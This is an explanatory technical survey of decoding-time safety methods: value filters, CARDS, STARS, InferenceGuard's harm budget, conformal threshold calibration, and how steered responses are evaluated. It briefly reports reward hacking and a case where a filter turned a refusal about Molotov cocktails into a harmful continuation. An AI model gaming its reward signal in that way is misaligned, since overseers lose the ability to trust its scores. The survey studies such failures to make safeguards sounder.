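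An error slightly larger than 0.1 could put B below the threshold. The filter would then remove B, move 60% of the probability to C and D, and cut expected helpfulness from 0.57 to 0.38. Under reweighting, errors of that size would shift at most 18% of the probability. A filter is therefore safer than reweighting when values lie well above or well below c, and riskier when many likely tokens have values close to c.

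Errors of this size are realistic. The scorer's predicted probabilities differed from the observed rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, although it was good at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. A developer can correct an error that is the same for every token by adjusting the threshold, but errors that vary from token to token are harder to fix.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove that filtering keeps a higher average V than reweighting under one kind of noise, if certain conditions hold. The comparison favours the filter from the start, because the filter requires every token to reach c, while reweighting only requires the average to reach c.

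### How the filter did in tests

The experiments used prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three datasets that include requests for harmful help. Einbinder and colleagues name three base models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, but the results they label by model come from Mistral 7B. They compared the filter with ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, and gave all four methods the same estimates of V. This is a good way to compare decision rules, but it doesn't test the original methods. CARDS, for example, normally judges passages but had to judge single tokens here.

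The user sets a target rate of false interventions, meaning changes to responses that would have been safe anyway, and the software works out the threshold from it. On HH-RLHF, where 84% of the base model's responses were harmless, the filter gave these results:

| Target rate of false interventions | Responses left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
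| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

The mildest setting brought no measurable gain, and the strictest changed many more responses than the one before it without making them any safer. The fall in helpfulness is partly intended, since the judge counted a refusal to help with a crime as unhelpful. (The judge was also the model that had labelled the scorer's training data.)

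The filter's clearest advantage was that its responses stayed much closer to the base model's, while the other methods changed every response. At a given level of safety, the filter's helpfulness was about the same as theirs or somewhat better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but it had no such advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. When the base model's response was already safe, the other methods sometimes made it worse, and the filter mostly didn't.

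An intervention can be as small as one word. When asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, the base model warned against tampering with them "without permission" and then gave instructions. The filtered response used "authorization" instead of "permission" and went on to advise against the idea. The filter can also make a safe response unsafe. In a reply about Molotov cocktails, it changed a few words of a refusal, and the new version went on to describe how one is made. An exact filter would have blocked that ending, so the scorer must have overestimated V.

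Einbinder and colleagues then added four levels of random noise to the estimates. Across 15 comparisons, including those without noise, the filter produced more harmless responses than Controlled Decoding in 14. The table shows the runs without noise and those where the noise was as large as the normal spread of the scores.

| Dataset | Base model | Filter, no noise | Filter, noise | Controlled Decoding, no noise | Controlled Decoding, noise |
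|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.850 | 0.795 | 0.825 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.890 | 0.885 | 0.900 |

The evidence for robustness is weaker than it looks from the count. The study ran Controlled Decoding at λ = 0.2, the lowest strength it used, so that both methods would meet a similar threshold. At that strength, V can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22, so there was little steering for noise to disturb. The filter mostly stayed ahead because it already led without noise, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it lost 8.5 points while Controlled Decoding lost none. Each figure also has a standard error of about two points, so the three-point lead on HH-RLHF without noise is inconclusive.

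### Accepting or rejecting whole passages

Checking every token means scoring text that often stops in the middle of a thought. CARDS, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, introduced, waits for a natural break:

1. The base model writes until its uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, rises above a set level. A cap such as 32 tokens stops passages that run too long.
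2. An ordinary reward model scores the response so far, including the new passage.
3. The software accepts the passage with probability min(1, exp(λ · (r − c))), where r is the reward.
4. If it rejects the passage, the base model writes another from the same point.

The method relies on models predicting words with fairly high confidence within a phrase and lower confidence where a new phrase begins. The reward threshold rises steadily as the response grows, because longer prefixes tend to get higher rewards. A fixed threshold would be too strict at the start or too lenient at the end.

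The acceptance rule combines filtering and reweighting. Passages above the threshold keep their relative odds, as in a filter, while those below it become less likely the further they fall short. In the toy example with c = 0.5 and λ = 10, the rule would accept A 5% of the times the base model proposed it, leaving A with a final probability of 0.05. As λ grows, the rule approaches a hard threshold.

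With LLaMA 7B, GPT-4 gave CARDS an average score of 6.28 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 5.26 for the unsteered model, 5.82 for ARGS and 5.80 for best-of-20. Safety improved much less, with the share of successful attacks on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, falling from 100% to 93%. With Mistral 7B, CARDS raised the average reward to 12.49, compared with 8.85 for ARGS, but GPT-4 rated the two almost equally, at 7.65 and 7.57. A much higher reward without a similar difference in GPT-4's ratings is a warning sign of reward hacking, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a risk.

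### How passage length changes the result

Longer passages need fewer scorer calls, but each rejection discards more text. Suppose a response has 120 tokens, the base model chooses a bad token 2% of the time, and the scorer catches every bad token at the end of the passage containing it.

| Passage length | Chance that a passage passes | Tokens written in total | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 122 | 122 |
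| 15 | 74% | 162 | 11 |
| 30 | 55% | 220 | 7 |
| 120 | 9% | 1,355 | 11 |

At 120 tokens the method is ordinary rejection sampling on whole responses, and it writes more than eight times as much text as with 15-token passages. Li and colleagues' measurements for 128-token responses from LLaMA 7B have the same shape:

| What the reward model scores | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Minutes per 100 responses |
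|---|---|---|---|
| Each candidate token (ARGS) | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| Passages (CARDS) | 833 | 39 | 76 |
| Whole responses (rejection sampling) | 2,554 | 20 | 224 |

The figures imply that CARDS's passages averaged about 21 tokens and that the base model wrote between six and seven passages for each one kept.

Length also affects how well the scores predict the final reward. Li and colleagues found that rewards at their natural breaks correlated strongly with the reward of the full response, and concluded that an ordinary reward model can be used in place of V at those points. *TreeBoN* (2024) disputes this for responses of more than 128 tokens. Rewards a third of the way through these responses correlated little with the final reward, even when the passages were complete in meaning, so a threshold applied that early would accept and reject passages almost at random.

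*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) uses the same acceptance rule and rising threshold but cuts the text into passages of equal length. This avoids the entropy calculation and makes it easier to process many responses together, which Li and colleagues name as an unsolved problem for CARDS. But a passage can end anywhere. If a cut falls just before "Never do this" in the answer about bleach and ammonia, the scorer evaluates only the dangerous half.

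In Quamar and colleagues' tests, STARS did about as well as best-of-10, which used a similar amount of computation. STARS had the higher win rate in 10 of 18 comparisons across six models and three datasets. No gap was larger than 3.2 points, and with 300 prompts per comparison, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

### InferenceGuard's safety budget

Separate checks can miss harm that builds up. Ten passages may each be slightly harmful and pass individually, though together they make an unacceptable response. InferenceGuard's harm budget, which Ji and colleagues set at 10 in their experiments, covers the whole response and so can catch this. Leaving aside a discount that makes later harm count slightly less, the software updates the remaining budget z after each token:

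z_new = z − cost of the new token

A response that has used up its budget gets a very large penalty. If the budget starts at 10 and three passages use 4, 5 and 3, it falls to 6, then 1, then −2, and the software rejects the third passage.

In InferenceGuard's main experiments, the base model wrote 128 continuations at a time, each 32 tokens long. InferenceGuard penalised any that were over budget, or that a small trained network predicted would end over budget, and kept the best quarter according to the task score. If every continuation failed, it tried again and blocked the failed tokens at the positions where they had occurred. After the second round, it proceeded with the continuations it had, even if they had all failed.

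The proof that responses stay within the budget treats the penalty for going over as infinite. Any chance of going over would make the expected penalty infinite, so a decoder with a finite expected penalty has no chance of going over. The guarantee depends mostly on the assumptions that such a decoder exists for the prompt and that the search finds the best one. A search over 128 continuations, guided by a trained network, only approximates the best decoder.

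The argument also depends on costs never being negative, so that the budget can't go back up. But the cost model in the experiments gives negative scores, and the unsteered Beaver-7B-v3 averaged −2.89. Unless the software treats negative scores as zero, harmless text can raise the budget enough for harmful text to pass. If a passage scoring −4 came before the third passage in the example, the budget would run 6, 1, 5, 2, and the same harmful passage would pass.

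Results for Alpaca 7B, a model without safety training, show the benefit of using a budget over a multiplier. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses going at once, was tested separately with the multiplier and with the budget.

| Method | Average cost | Responses within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Beam search with a fixed multiplier | −1.02 | 50.2% | 32 |
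| Beam search with a budget | 0.64 | 58.9% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard without the trained network | −0.63 | 88.1% | 65 |
| InferenceGuard | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |

Beam search had a lower average cost with the multiplier than with the budget, but the budget kept more responses within the limit. A user who cares about the share of acceptable responses would therefore have chosen the wrong version by comparing average costs. On Beaver-7B-v3, best-of-200 with a budget kept 97.8% of responses within the limit, so the more elaborate beam search added only about two percentage points.

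The same cost model that steered the search also determines whether a response is "within budget", and it can pass useless text. When ARGS followed the cost model alone, 98.4% of its responses on Beaver-7B-v3 stayed within budget, but the examples are barely grammatical and the average reward fell from 5.83 to 0.01. The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, so it limits harm only as well as those scores measure it. Ji and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee would hold against users who deliberately try to get around it.

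## Setting the threshold

Every method that rejects text or sets a minimum for an objective needs a threshold (c), but a reward model's scores have no natural cutoff. Training uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score would fit the data just as well. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and scores from different reward models needn't be comparable. When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with ARGS, the responses averaged 3.23 on the reward model that guided them and −4.58 on a different one. A threshold of zero would accept the average response on the first scale and reject it on the second.

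An estimate of V has a fixed scale because it is a probability. But the estimates in Einbinder and colleagues' tests were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so with a threshold of 0.5, the true probability at the cutoff might be 0.35 or 0.65.

A threshold is meaningful only when developers tie it to something people can interpret, such as the share of responses scoring above it that are acceptable. Developers can do this in at least four ways.

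| Procedure | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled score bands | Scored responses, each labelled acceptable or not | Nothing formal, only an estimate from the sample |
| Bound on false interventions | Exact values of V and the base model's share of acceptable responses | A limit on needless changes |
| Conformal calibration | Acceptable responses that the base model wrote to new prompts | The same kind of limit, with any scorer |
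| A threshold for each prompt | Several scored responses or candidate tokens per prompt | The highest average utility for a reward of limited size, but no minimum level |

### Labelling responses in each score band

The simplest procedure is to label some responses and find the score above which most are acceptable. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, the researchers had Zephyr 7B answer prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and scored the responses for harmlessness. The scores ran from −36 to 0. They divided this range into six equal bands, took the same number of responses from each and had GPT-4 label them. The share labeled harmless rose with the score and was over 90% for responses at −12 or above. They took −12 as an example of a sufficient threshold for SITAlign, their method of requiring secondary objectives to meet a minimum score.

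From the description, the sample seems to have included only 20 responses per band, which would put 40 at −12 or above. If 36 of those were harmless, the true share could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. Equal numbers per band also don't reflect real use, where most passing responses might score just above −12, in the riskier of the two top bands. The 90% figure also leaves out the harmless responses that score below −12, which a strict filter would discard.

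As the researchers raised the threshold, the win-tie rate on the secondary objective rose slightly and then levelled off, while the rate for helpfulness fell. A threshold of −12 gave a 50% win-tie rate for harmlessness with Zephyr 7B, and −0.5 gave the same rate for humour with MPT 7B Chat. The thresholds were very different because the two reward models use different scales.

A threshold that works for one set of prompts may not work for another, even with the same reward model. Suppose the threshold is −12, and 95% of harmless responses and 40% of harmful ones score above it. If 80% of all responses are harmless, about 90% of those above the threshold are harmless. On more dangerous prompts, where only 40% of responses are harmless, that figure drops to 61%.

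SITAlign also applies the threshold only to an average over possible next tokens, so the 90% figure doesn't describe what the decoder will produce.

The researchers consider a threshold fairly easy to choose in practice, and suggest using GPT-4's win rates or human feedback, which is reasonable for a first guess. For a filter on finished responses, it would be better to label a random sample from the intended use, choose the threshold c using those labels, and then check it on a second sample. If 285 of 300 new responses above c are acceptable, the true share of acceptable responses above c is probably between 92% and 97%.

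### A bound on false interventions

A developer can also choose the threshold c to limit the harm a filter does through false interventions. In value-filtered decoding, a false intervention happens when V drops below c partway through a response that would have recovered. The bleach answer could trigger one if V dropped below c after the first sentence, before the warning.

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. Write p for the share of the base model's responses to a prompt that are acceptable. For that prompt,

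P( V ever drops below c, given an acceptable response ) ≤ c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

If p is 90% for every prompt, the second fraction is 1/9, so a threshold of 0.5 gives a bound of 11% and a threshold of 0.2 gives a bound of 2.8%.

The proof follows the odds of failure as the model writes. Let S be the current odds of failure divided by the odds at the start:

S = [ (1 − V) / V ] / [ (1 − p) / p ]

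S starts at 1 because V starts at p. By Bayes' rule, S also equals the probability of the text so far among responses that end badly, divided by its probability among responses that end well. Averaging S over the responses that end well weights each text's S by its probability among them, which cancels the denominator. The remaining terms are the texts' probabilities among responses that end badly, and these add up to 1. The average is therefore 1 at every token.

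S is never negative and always averages 1 over acceptable responses, so it can't often become large. Suppose we stop following each acceptable response the first time its S passes 9. The average S at the stopping points is still at most 1, so S can pass 9 in at most one acceptable response in nine. This is Ville's inequality. With p at 90%, the odds of failure start at 1 to 9. A V below 0.5 means the odds of failure are worse than even, so S must have passed 9. A V below 0.2 means they are worse than 4 to 1, which requires an S above 36, and at most 1/36, or 2.8%, of acceptable responses can reach that.

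The toy example confirms the averaging step. If we take its prefix as the start, S rises to 3.44 after token A and falls to 0.57, 0.10 and 0.05 after B, C and D. The four tokens begin 22%, 39%, 29% and 10% of acceptable responses, so the weighted average of S is 1. The bound can be loose, as the example also shows. At c = 0.3 it is 50%, but at this token the filter would change only the 22% of acceptable responses that begin with A.

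For a mixture of prompts, the theorem averages (1 − p)/p over the prompts behind acceptable responses. Prompts with a high p supply more of those responses, and once we account for this, the average depends only on the overall acceptable share. A developer can therefore use a single figure for the whole service:

| Threshold (c) | Bound if 90% of responses are acceptable | Bound if 84% are acceptable |
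|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 76% |

Needless changes may still affect some users more than others. If half the prompts have a p of 99% and the other half 81%, the overall bound at c = 0.5 is again 11%, but the separate bounds are 1% and 23%. People who ask about sensitive subjects would probably see most of the needless changes.

All of this requires the exact V. With an estimate of V, S may not average 1, and the bound can fail. A scorer that rates every prefix 20 points too low could push many good responses below c.

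### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration avoids the need for an exact V by counting how often the scorer actually makes the filter intervene. Einbinder and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Have the base model answer new prompts without the filter, and keep only the acceptable responses.
2. Score each response at every token and record its lowest estimated V.
3. Choose a target rate of false interventions, α.
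4. Set c as high as possible while at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of the n recorded values fall below it, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

With 99 acceptable responses and a target of 10%, the threshold c may flag at most 100 × 0.10 − 1 = 9 of them. If the recorded values are all different, c is the tenth lowest.

The guarantee comes from ranking a new acceptable response with the 99 calibration responses by their lowest values. If the new response comes from the same source as the others, its lowest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The filter changes the response only if that value is below the tenth-lowest calibration value. This would put it in one of the bottom ten places, which has a 10% chance. The guarantee holds however accurate the scorer is, because it requires only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration responses and the new one would be equally likely in any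 order.

A stricter target requires more data, with at least 9 acceptable responses for a 10% target and at least 99 for a 1% target. The formula allows no threshold with fewer. At those minimum sizes, c can't exceed the lowest value in the set.

The 10% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99, the true rate will usually be between 5% and 16%. Einbinder and colleagues started from 1,000 responses per dataset, of which 79% to 86% were acceptable. A set that large narrows the range to about two percentage points either side of the target. In their tests, the measured rate of false interventions stayed close to the target at every setting.

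The guarantee doesn't cover unacceptable responses that the filter misses. If the scorer returned random numbers, calibration would still hold false interventions to 10%, but the filter would flag only about 10% of the unacceptable responses. A better scorer allows a higher threshold for the same target, so the filter catches more of them.

The target is a poor guide to safety. A target of 25% made responses on HH-RLHF safer, but on BeaverTails 85.5% of responses were harmless, compared with 86% for the base model. The target also limits how many good responses the filter changes but not what they become, so cases like the reply about Molotov cocktails can still occur.

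### Limiting the misses

A similar rule can limit misses, but it needs labelled examples of unacceptable output too. *CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate phones, gives each proposed action a risk score and carries out only actions at or below a threshold. It sets the threshold as high as possible while

( harmful actions let through + 1 ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ α

With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones. The limit is a share of all proposed actions, including blocked ones, so if the rule blocks half of all proposed actions, up to 2% of those that go ahead could be harmful.

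A developer could apply the same calculation to finished text, showing a response only if its score reaches c and otherwise returning a standard refusal. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies the general form of the rule to competing objectives. It keeps a measure such as the rate of safety violations below a limit and treats the language models as black boxes.

These rules limit an average. *IntroConformal* (2026), which removes doubtful claims from answers about images, uses a stricter rule that keeps the error rate below the limit with a stated probability, such as 90%. It adds a safety margin to the error rate measured on n examples. For a 90% probability, the margin is √(ln 10 / 2n), or about 3.4 percentage points with 1,000 examples, so a limit of 10% requires a measured rate of 6.6% or less. The margin applies to one threshold fixed in advance, and trying many thresholds weakens the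 guarantee. In the paper's calculation, testing each threshold separately at 10% ensures only 17% for all of them together.

According to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), removing claims often leaves responses incomplete or unhelpful, and having a language model repair them can introduce new false claims. The paper instead proposes sampling whole responses from the region where the model's confidence is high.

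Steering is harder to calibrate than blocking. Making a blocking rule stricter only removes responses, so the number of bad ones shown can't rise. Making a steering rule stricter can replace a good response with a bad one. The ordinary conformal proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address this problem. They start with a safe model, whose failure rate is already acceptable, and a new model that performs better but may be less safe. The combined model gives each response y a probability

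q(y) ∝ min( p_new(y), k · p_safe(y) )

The number k limits how far the new model can raise a response's probability relative to the safe model's. The lowest k gives the safe model, and a high enough k gives the new one.

In this example, the four toy tokens are complete responses. The new model assigns them the usual probabilities, and the safe model assigns the same probabilities in reverse order, with 0.05 on A and 0.50 on D.

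| k | Probability of A | Unacceptable responses | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the safe model) | 0.05 | 15.5% | 0.42 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 25% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 29% | 0.56 |
| 10 (the new model) | 0.50 | 54% | 0.74 |

A user who tolerates a 25% failure rate would get a k of about 0.65. The software can estimate failure rates without running the combined model, by reweighting labelled responses from the safe model. At k = 0.65, the combined model writes A about twice as often as the safe model does, so each recorded failure after A counts about twice as much. The search starts at the safe end and stops before the first k whose estimated failure rate, plus an allowance for the unknown next response, exceeds the limit, even if a later k would meet it.

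For a loss of 0 or 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected failure rate is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

Here α is the failure limit, and ε measures the proportional change in k if one calibration example were replaced by another. With a limit of 10% and an ε of 0.02, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these take too long to compute after several rounds of data collection, so the software approximates them.

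They tested a related rule on an existing dataset of medical answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, already split into separate claims. The rule drops claims with low confidence scores and limits the share of the remaining claims that are false. Raising the threshold can increase that share. For example, if an answer contains a false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and true ones at 0.8 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 keeps all three claims, while a threshold of 0.85 keeps only the false one. The rule kept the false share within every limit tested and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more.

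One test of the full method used a small language model, which wrote artificial sequences designed to resemble a problem in molecular biology. None of the tests involved chat responses. Without control, over 80% of the model's sequences were eventually invalid. Conformal policy control kept the rate near the chosen limit, and moderate limits slightly improved the best sequence found, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

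Using this method for controlled decoding would require a safe starting point. A base model that already exceeds the failure limit can't be that starting point, but a heavily steered decoder might be, with a lightly steered version as the new model. The guarantee would still hold only on average across prompts. Prinster and colleagues note that it is less informative about whether a particular response to a particular prompt is safe.

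### Computing a threshold for each prompt

A fixed threshold can be too easy to meet for one prompt and impossible to meet for another. Wang and colleagues compute a separate threshold for each prompt. Unlike the procedures above, theirs is meant to raise the user's average utility (how much the user values the responses) when the base model favors responses the user values less.

One approach treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other then responds. The first player chooses the reward, and the second, the decoder, reweights the base model's responses by exp(λ · reward). The first player can choose any reward between 0 and a maximum, B, even if it differs from the user's true utility.

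In one example, a user asks a political question and wants a neutral answer. The base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time. The user's utility is 1 for a left-leaning answer and 2 for a neutral one, and the steering strength (λ) is 1.

| Reward given to the decoder | Left-leaning answer | Neutral answer | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility: 1 and 2 | 77% | 23% | 1.23 |
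| Exaggerated: 0 and 3 | 31% | 69% | 1.69 |

The second reward works better because it widens the gap between the answers from 1 to 3. Raising λ to 3 and keeping the true utilities would produce the same probabilities. Reshaping the reward differs from steering harder only when there are more than two answers.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward between 0 and B is a step. It gives B to every response whose utility is above a threshold m and 0 to every response below it, and m equals the average utility that this reward produces. The reason is visible in the effect of a small change. Raising the reward of one response by a small amount changes average utility by

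λ · q(y) · ( u(y) − average utility )

per unit of reward, where u(y) is the response's utility and q(y) its current probability. If the response is better than average, a higher reward always helps, so its reward should go up to B. If it is worse than average, its reward should go down to 0. In the political example with B = 3, the average is 1.69, and only the neutral answer lies above it.

The threshold depends on the average, and the average depends on the threshold, so the software has to search for m. It samples responses from the base model and computes

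F(m) = average of w · (u − m), where w = exp(λB) if u ≥ m, and 1 otherwise

F falls steadily as m rises and is zero at the correct threshold, so the software can find the threshold by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In the toy example, with V as the utility, λ = 2 and B = 1, F is 0.03 at m = 0.70 and −0.08 at m = 0.75, and the search ends at m = 0.715. At that threshold, C and D get the full reward, A and B get none, and average V is 0.715. Ordinary reweighting by V at the same λ gives an average V of only 0.63.

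That comparison overstates the step's advantage. The step's KL divergence from the base model is 0.47 nats, while ordinary reweighting with a λ of about 3.2 reaches the same average at 0.38 nats. The step is the best choice when the size of the reward is limited, but the ordinary formula is still the best when the divergence is limited.

A hard step also reacts badly to noise, because a tiny error near m can change a reward from 0 to B. It gives every response above m the same reward, too. Wang and colleagues therefore use a smooth curve:

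reward = B / ( 1 + exp( −a · (u − m) ) )

The number a sets how sharply the reward rises. When a = 0, every response gets the same reward, so the base model's probabilities don't change. As a grows, the curve approaches the step. With a = 10 in the toy example, the rewards for A, B, C and D are about 0.01, 0.24, 0.86 and 0.91, so D again ranks slightly above C. In one of the tests, a sharp step worked well when B was small but lowered the average reward when B was large.

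The experiments used a reward model's score as the utility, with ten samples or candidate tokens for each threshold. SHP is a set of questions and answers from Reddit. The last column gives GPT-4's win-tie rate for the smoothed step against the ordinary reward.

| Base model and prompts | Decoder | No steering | Ordinary reward | Smoothed step | Win-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
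| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | Controlled Decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | Controlled Decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, SHP | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The smoothed step had the higher reward every time, and the win-tie rates suggest that reward hacking doesn't explain the gains. Those rates count ties as wins, though, so the 59.3% may not reflect much of an improvement. Wang and colleagues also compared the methods at the same λ, chosen to suit the ordinary reward, rather than at the same KL divergence, so some of the gain could come from steering harder, as it does in the two-answer example.

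The position of the threshold mattered much more than noise in the rewards. With Controlled Decoding on SHP, replacing m with the average reward of the base model's samples reduced the result from 3.37 to 3.18. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of one point to the rewards used for steering, ARGS with the smoothed step still averaged 3.31 on HH-RLHF, compared with 3.33 without the noise.

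Computing the thresholds takes almost no extra time. Controlled Decoding computes them before training the value function, and ARGS computes them at each token, which adds about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response.

However, m adjusts to whatever the base model can write, so it does not guarantee an acceptable response. If every likely response is poor, the decoder will promote the least poor ones. A user who needs a minimum level of safety still needs a fixed threshold and a way for the system to refuse.

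### When to recalibrate

A threshold is calibrated on data from a particular base model, set of users and scorer. Changing any of these can make the threshold invalid, even if the software still runs without errors.

A new base model produces different responses, so both the acceptable share and the lowest values of V will change. If the scorer takes the old model's hidden states as input, the developer will usually have to retrain it before resetting the threshold. Smaller adjustments, such as a new system prompt or sampling temperature, also change what the model produces.

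When new users bring different prompts, a filter can change a larger share of acceptable responses even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose it changes 10% of acceptable responses to general questions but would change 40% of those to questions about medicines. If questions about medicines grow to supply half of all acceptable responses, the overall rate rises to 25%. Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating after such a shift or accepting a looser guarantee, and they point to statistical tests that can detect a shift as new data arrive.

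A new scorer needs a new threshold, even if it ranks responses better, because its scores may be on a different scale. When Wang and colleagues' thresholds are used with Controlled Decoding, they are part of the value function's training data, so changing the reward model requires retraining the value function. ARGS recomputes the thresholds during decoding, but B and a may need tuning.

A regular check can catch unannounced changes. With a target of 10%, the filter should flag about 30 of 300 new acceptable responses. A count above 40 would be a good reason to recalibrate. The developer has to generate these responses with the filter turned off, because the service's logs contain only text the filter has already let through or changed.

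## Judging whether responses meet the objective

A calibrated threshold controls which text a decoder accepts, based on scores from the decoder's own scorer. That scorer can't also establish that the finished responses meet the user's objective, because steering favours high-scoring text, including text that scored highly by mistake. The responses must be checked by some means other than the scorer.

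### The order of an evaluation

Take the request "be helpful but keep it safe and short". Its usable translation asked for a high average helpfulness score, a safety score of at least 0.9 in 99% of responses, and at most 120 words every time. A developer could test a decoder built for it as follows:

1. Write down the requirement before looking at any results, including the share of responses that must pass and the kinds of prompt it covers.
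2. Choose evaluators that played no part in steering, in training the scorer or in setting the threshold.
3. Sample new prompts from the intended use.
4. Generate one response to each prompt with control and one without.
5. Count how many controlled responses meet each requirement.
6. Measure what control cost in helpfulness, fluency and similarity to the base model.

The first two steps interact because the 0.9 belongs to one safety model's scale, and a different evaluator has no equivalent number. The developer therefore has to restate the safety requirement in terms that an independent evaluator can apply, such as "99% of responses are safe under this written definition". The word limit needs no such change, because the word count is the requirement itself. Writing the counting code separately for the decoder and the test is still worthwhile, since a test that shares the decoder's bug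 about hyphenated words won't detect it.

Four kinds of evaluator are available, and they fail in different ways.

| Evaluator | What it can detect | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Anything code can compute from the text, such as length or format | Passes text that obeys the rule and fails the task |
| Reward or cost model | Qualities like those in its training labels | Misjudges unusual text, which steering produces more often |
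| Judge model | Any quality that someone can describe in a prompt | Responds to order, length and familiar wording, and may merge separate qualities |
| People | Whether the response is any use to them | Disagree with one another, cost a lot, and miss errors outside their expertise |

### Program checks

IFEval, from 2023, is the standard test of whether models follow checkable instructions. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it as about 540 instructions with 25 types of constraint, such as length, capital letters and JSON format. Models with only two billion parameters now score above 80% on it.

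In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned to follow those 25 types of constraint but not constraints in general. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop, but the researchers also chose constraints for their difficulty, so the drop doesn't measure overfitting alone. A developer who tunes a controlled decoder on a handful of rules should therefore test it on other rules.

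IFBench reports a strict score, which checks the response exactly as written, and a loose score, which first strips opening and closing lines and some formatting. A response that begins "Sure, here it is" can therefore still pass under loose scoring. If another program will read the output, only the strict score matters.

A program can check whether a response follows a rule but not whether the response is good, just as a schema check accepts valid JSON with wrong values. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A response can follow that rule and still be useless as a recipe. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pass program checks, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, while its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. This result came from training the model's weights, but steering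 its decoding toward a checkable rule could also improve compliance while lowering quality.

Many constraints on style or situation can't be checked by code at all. FollowBench, another instruction-following test, uses a judge model for these.

### Reward models as evaluators

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model had to score the one correct response higher than three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The results below are for the highest-scoring dedicated reward model in the paper's list and for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

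| Test | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Several equally good answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The small reward model did better on safety and the large judge did better on mathematics, so average scores are a poor guide to choosing an evaluator. Both did badly at judging whether responses followed precise instructions. The researchers had used programs to decide which of those responses were right, so a program is a better choice than either model when one can be written.

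Even 96.7% accuracy on safety is weak evidence that a single cutoff score will separate safe responses from dangerous ones, because the test compares responses to the same prompt. A reward model can rank those correctly and still score a safe answer to one question below a dangerous answer to another. A developer who wants to count responses above a cutoff needs scores that are comparable across prompts, and has to check that separately with labelled responses.

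*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse models when used for fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new version correlate well with results in best-of-N sampling. They still warn against simply choosing the top-scoring model for fine-tuning, because results can drop sharply if the reward model and the model it trains come from different families.

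### Judge models and the order of the answers

A judge model is the most flexible automatic evaluator because it needs only a prompt that describes the quality to be judged. In the 2023 work that popularised the method, strong judge models matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time. Judge models' best-known fault is position bias, which means that the verdict on two responses can depend on which one comes first.

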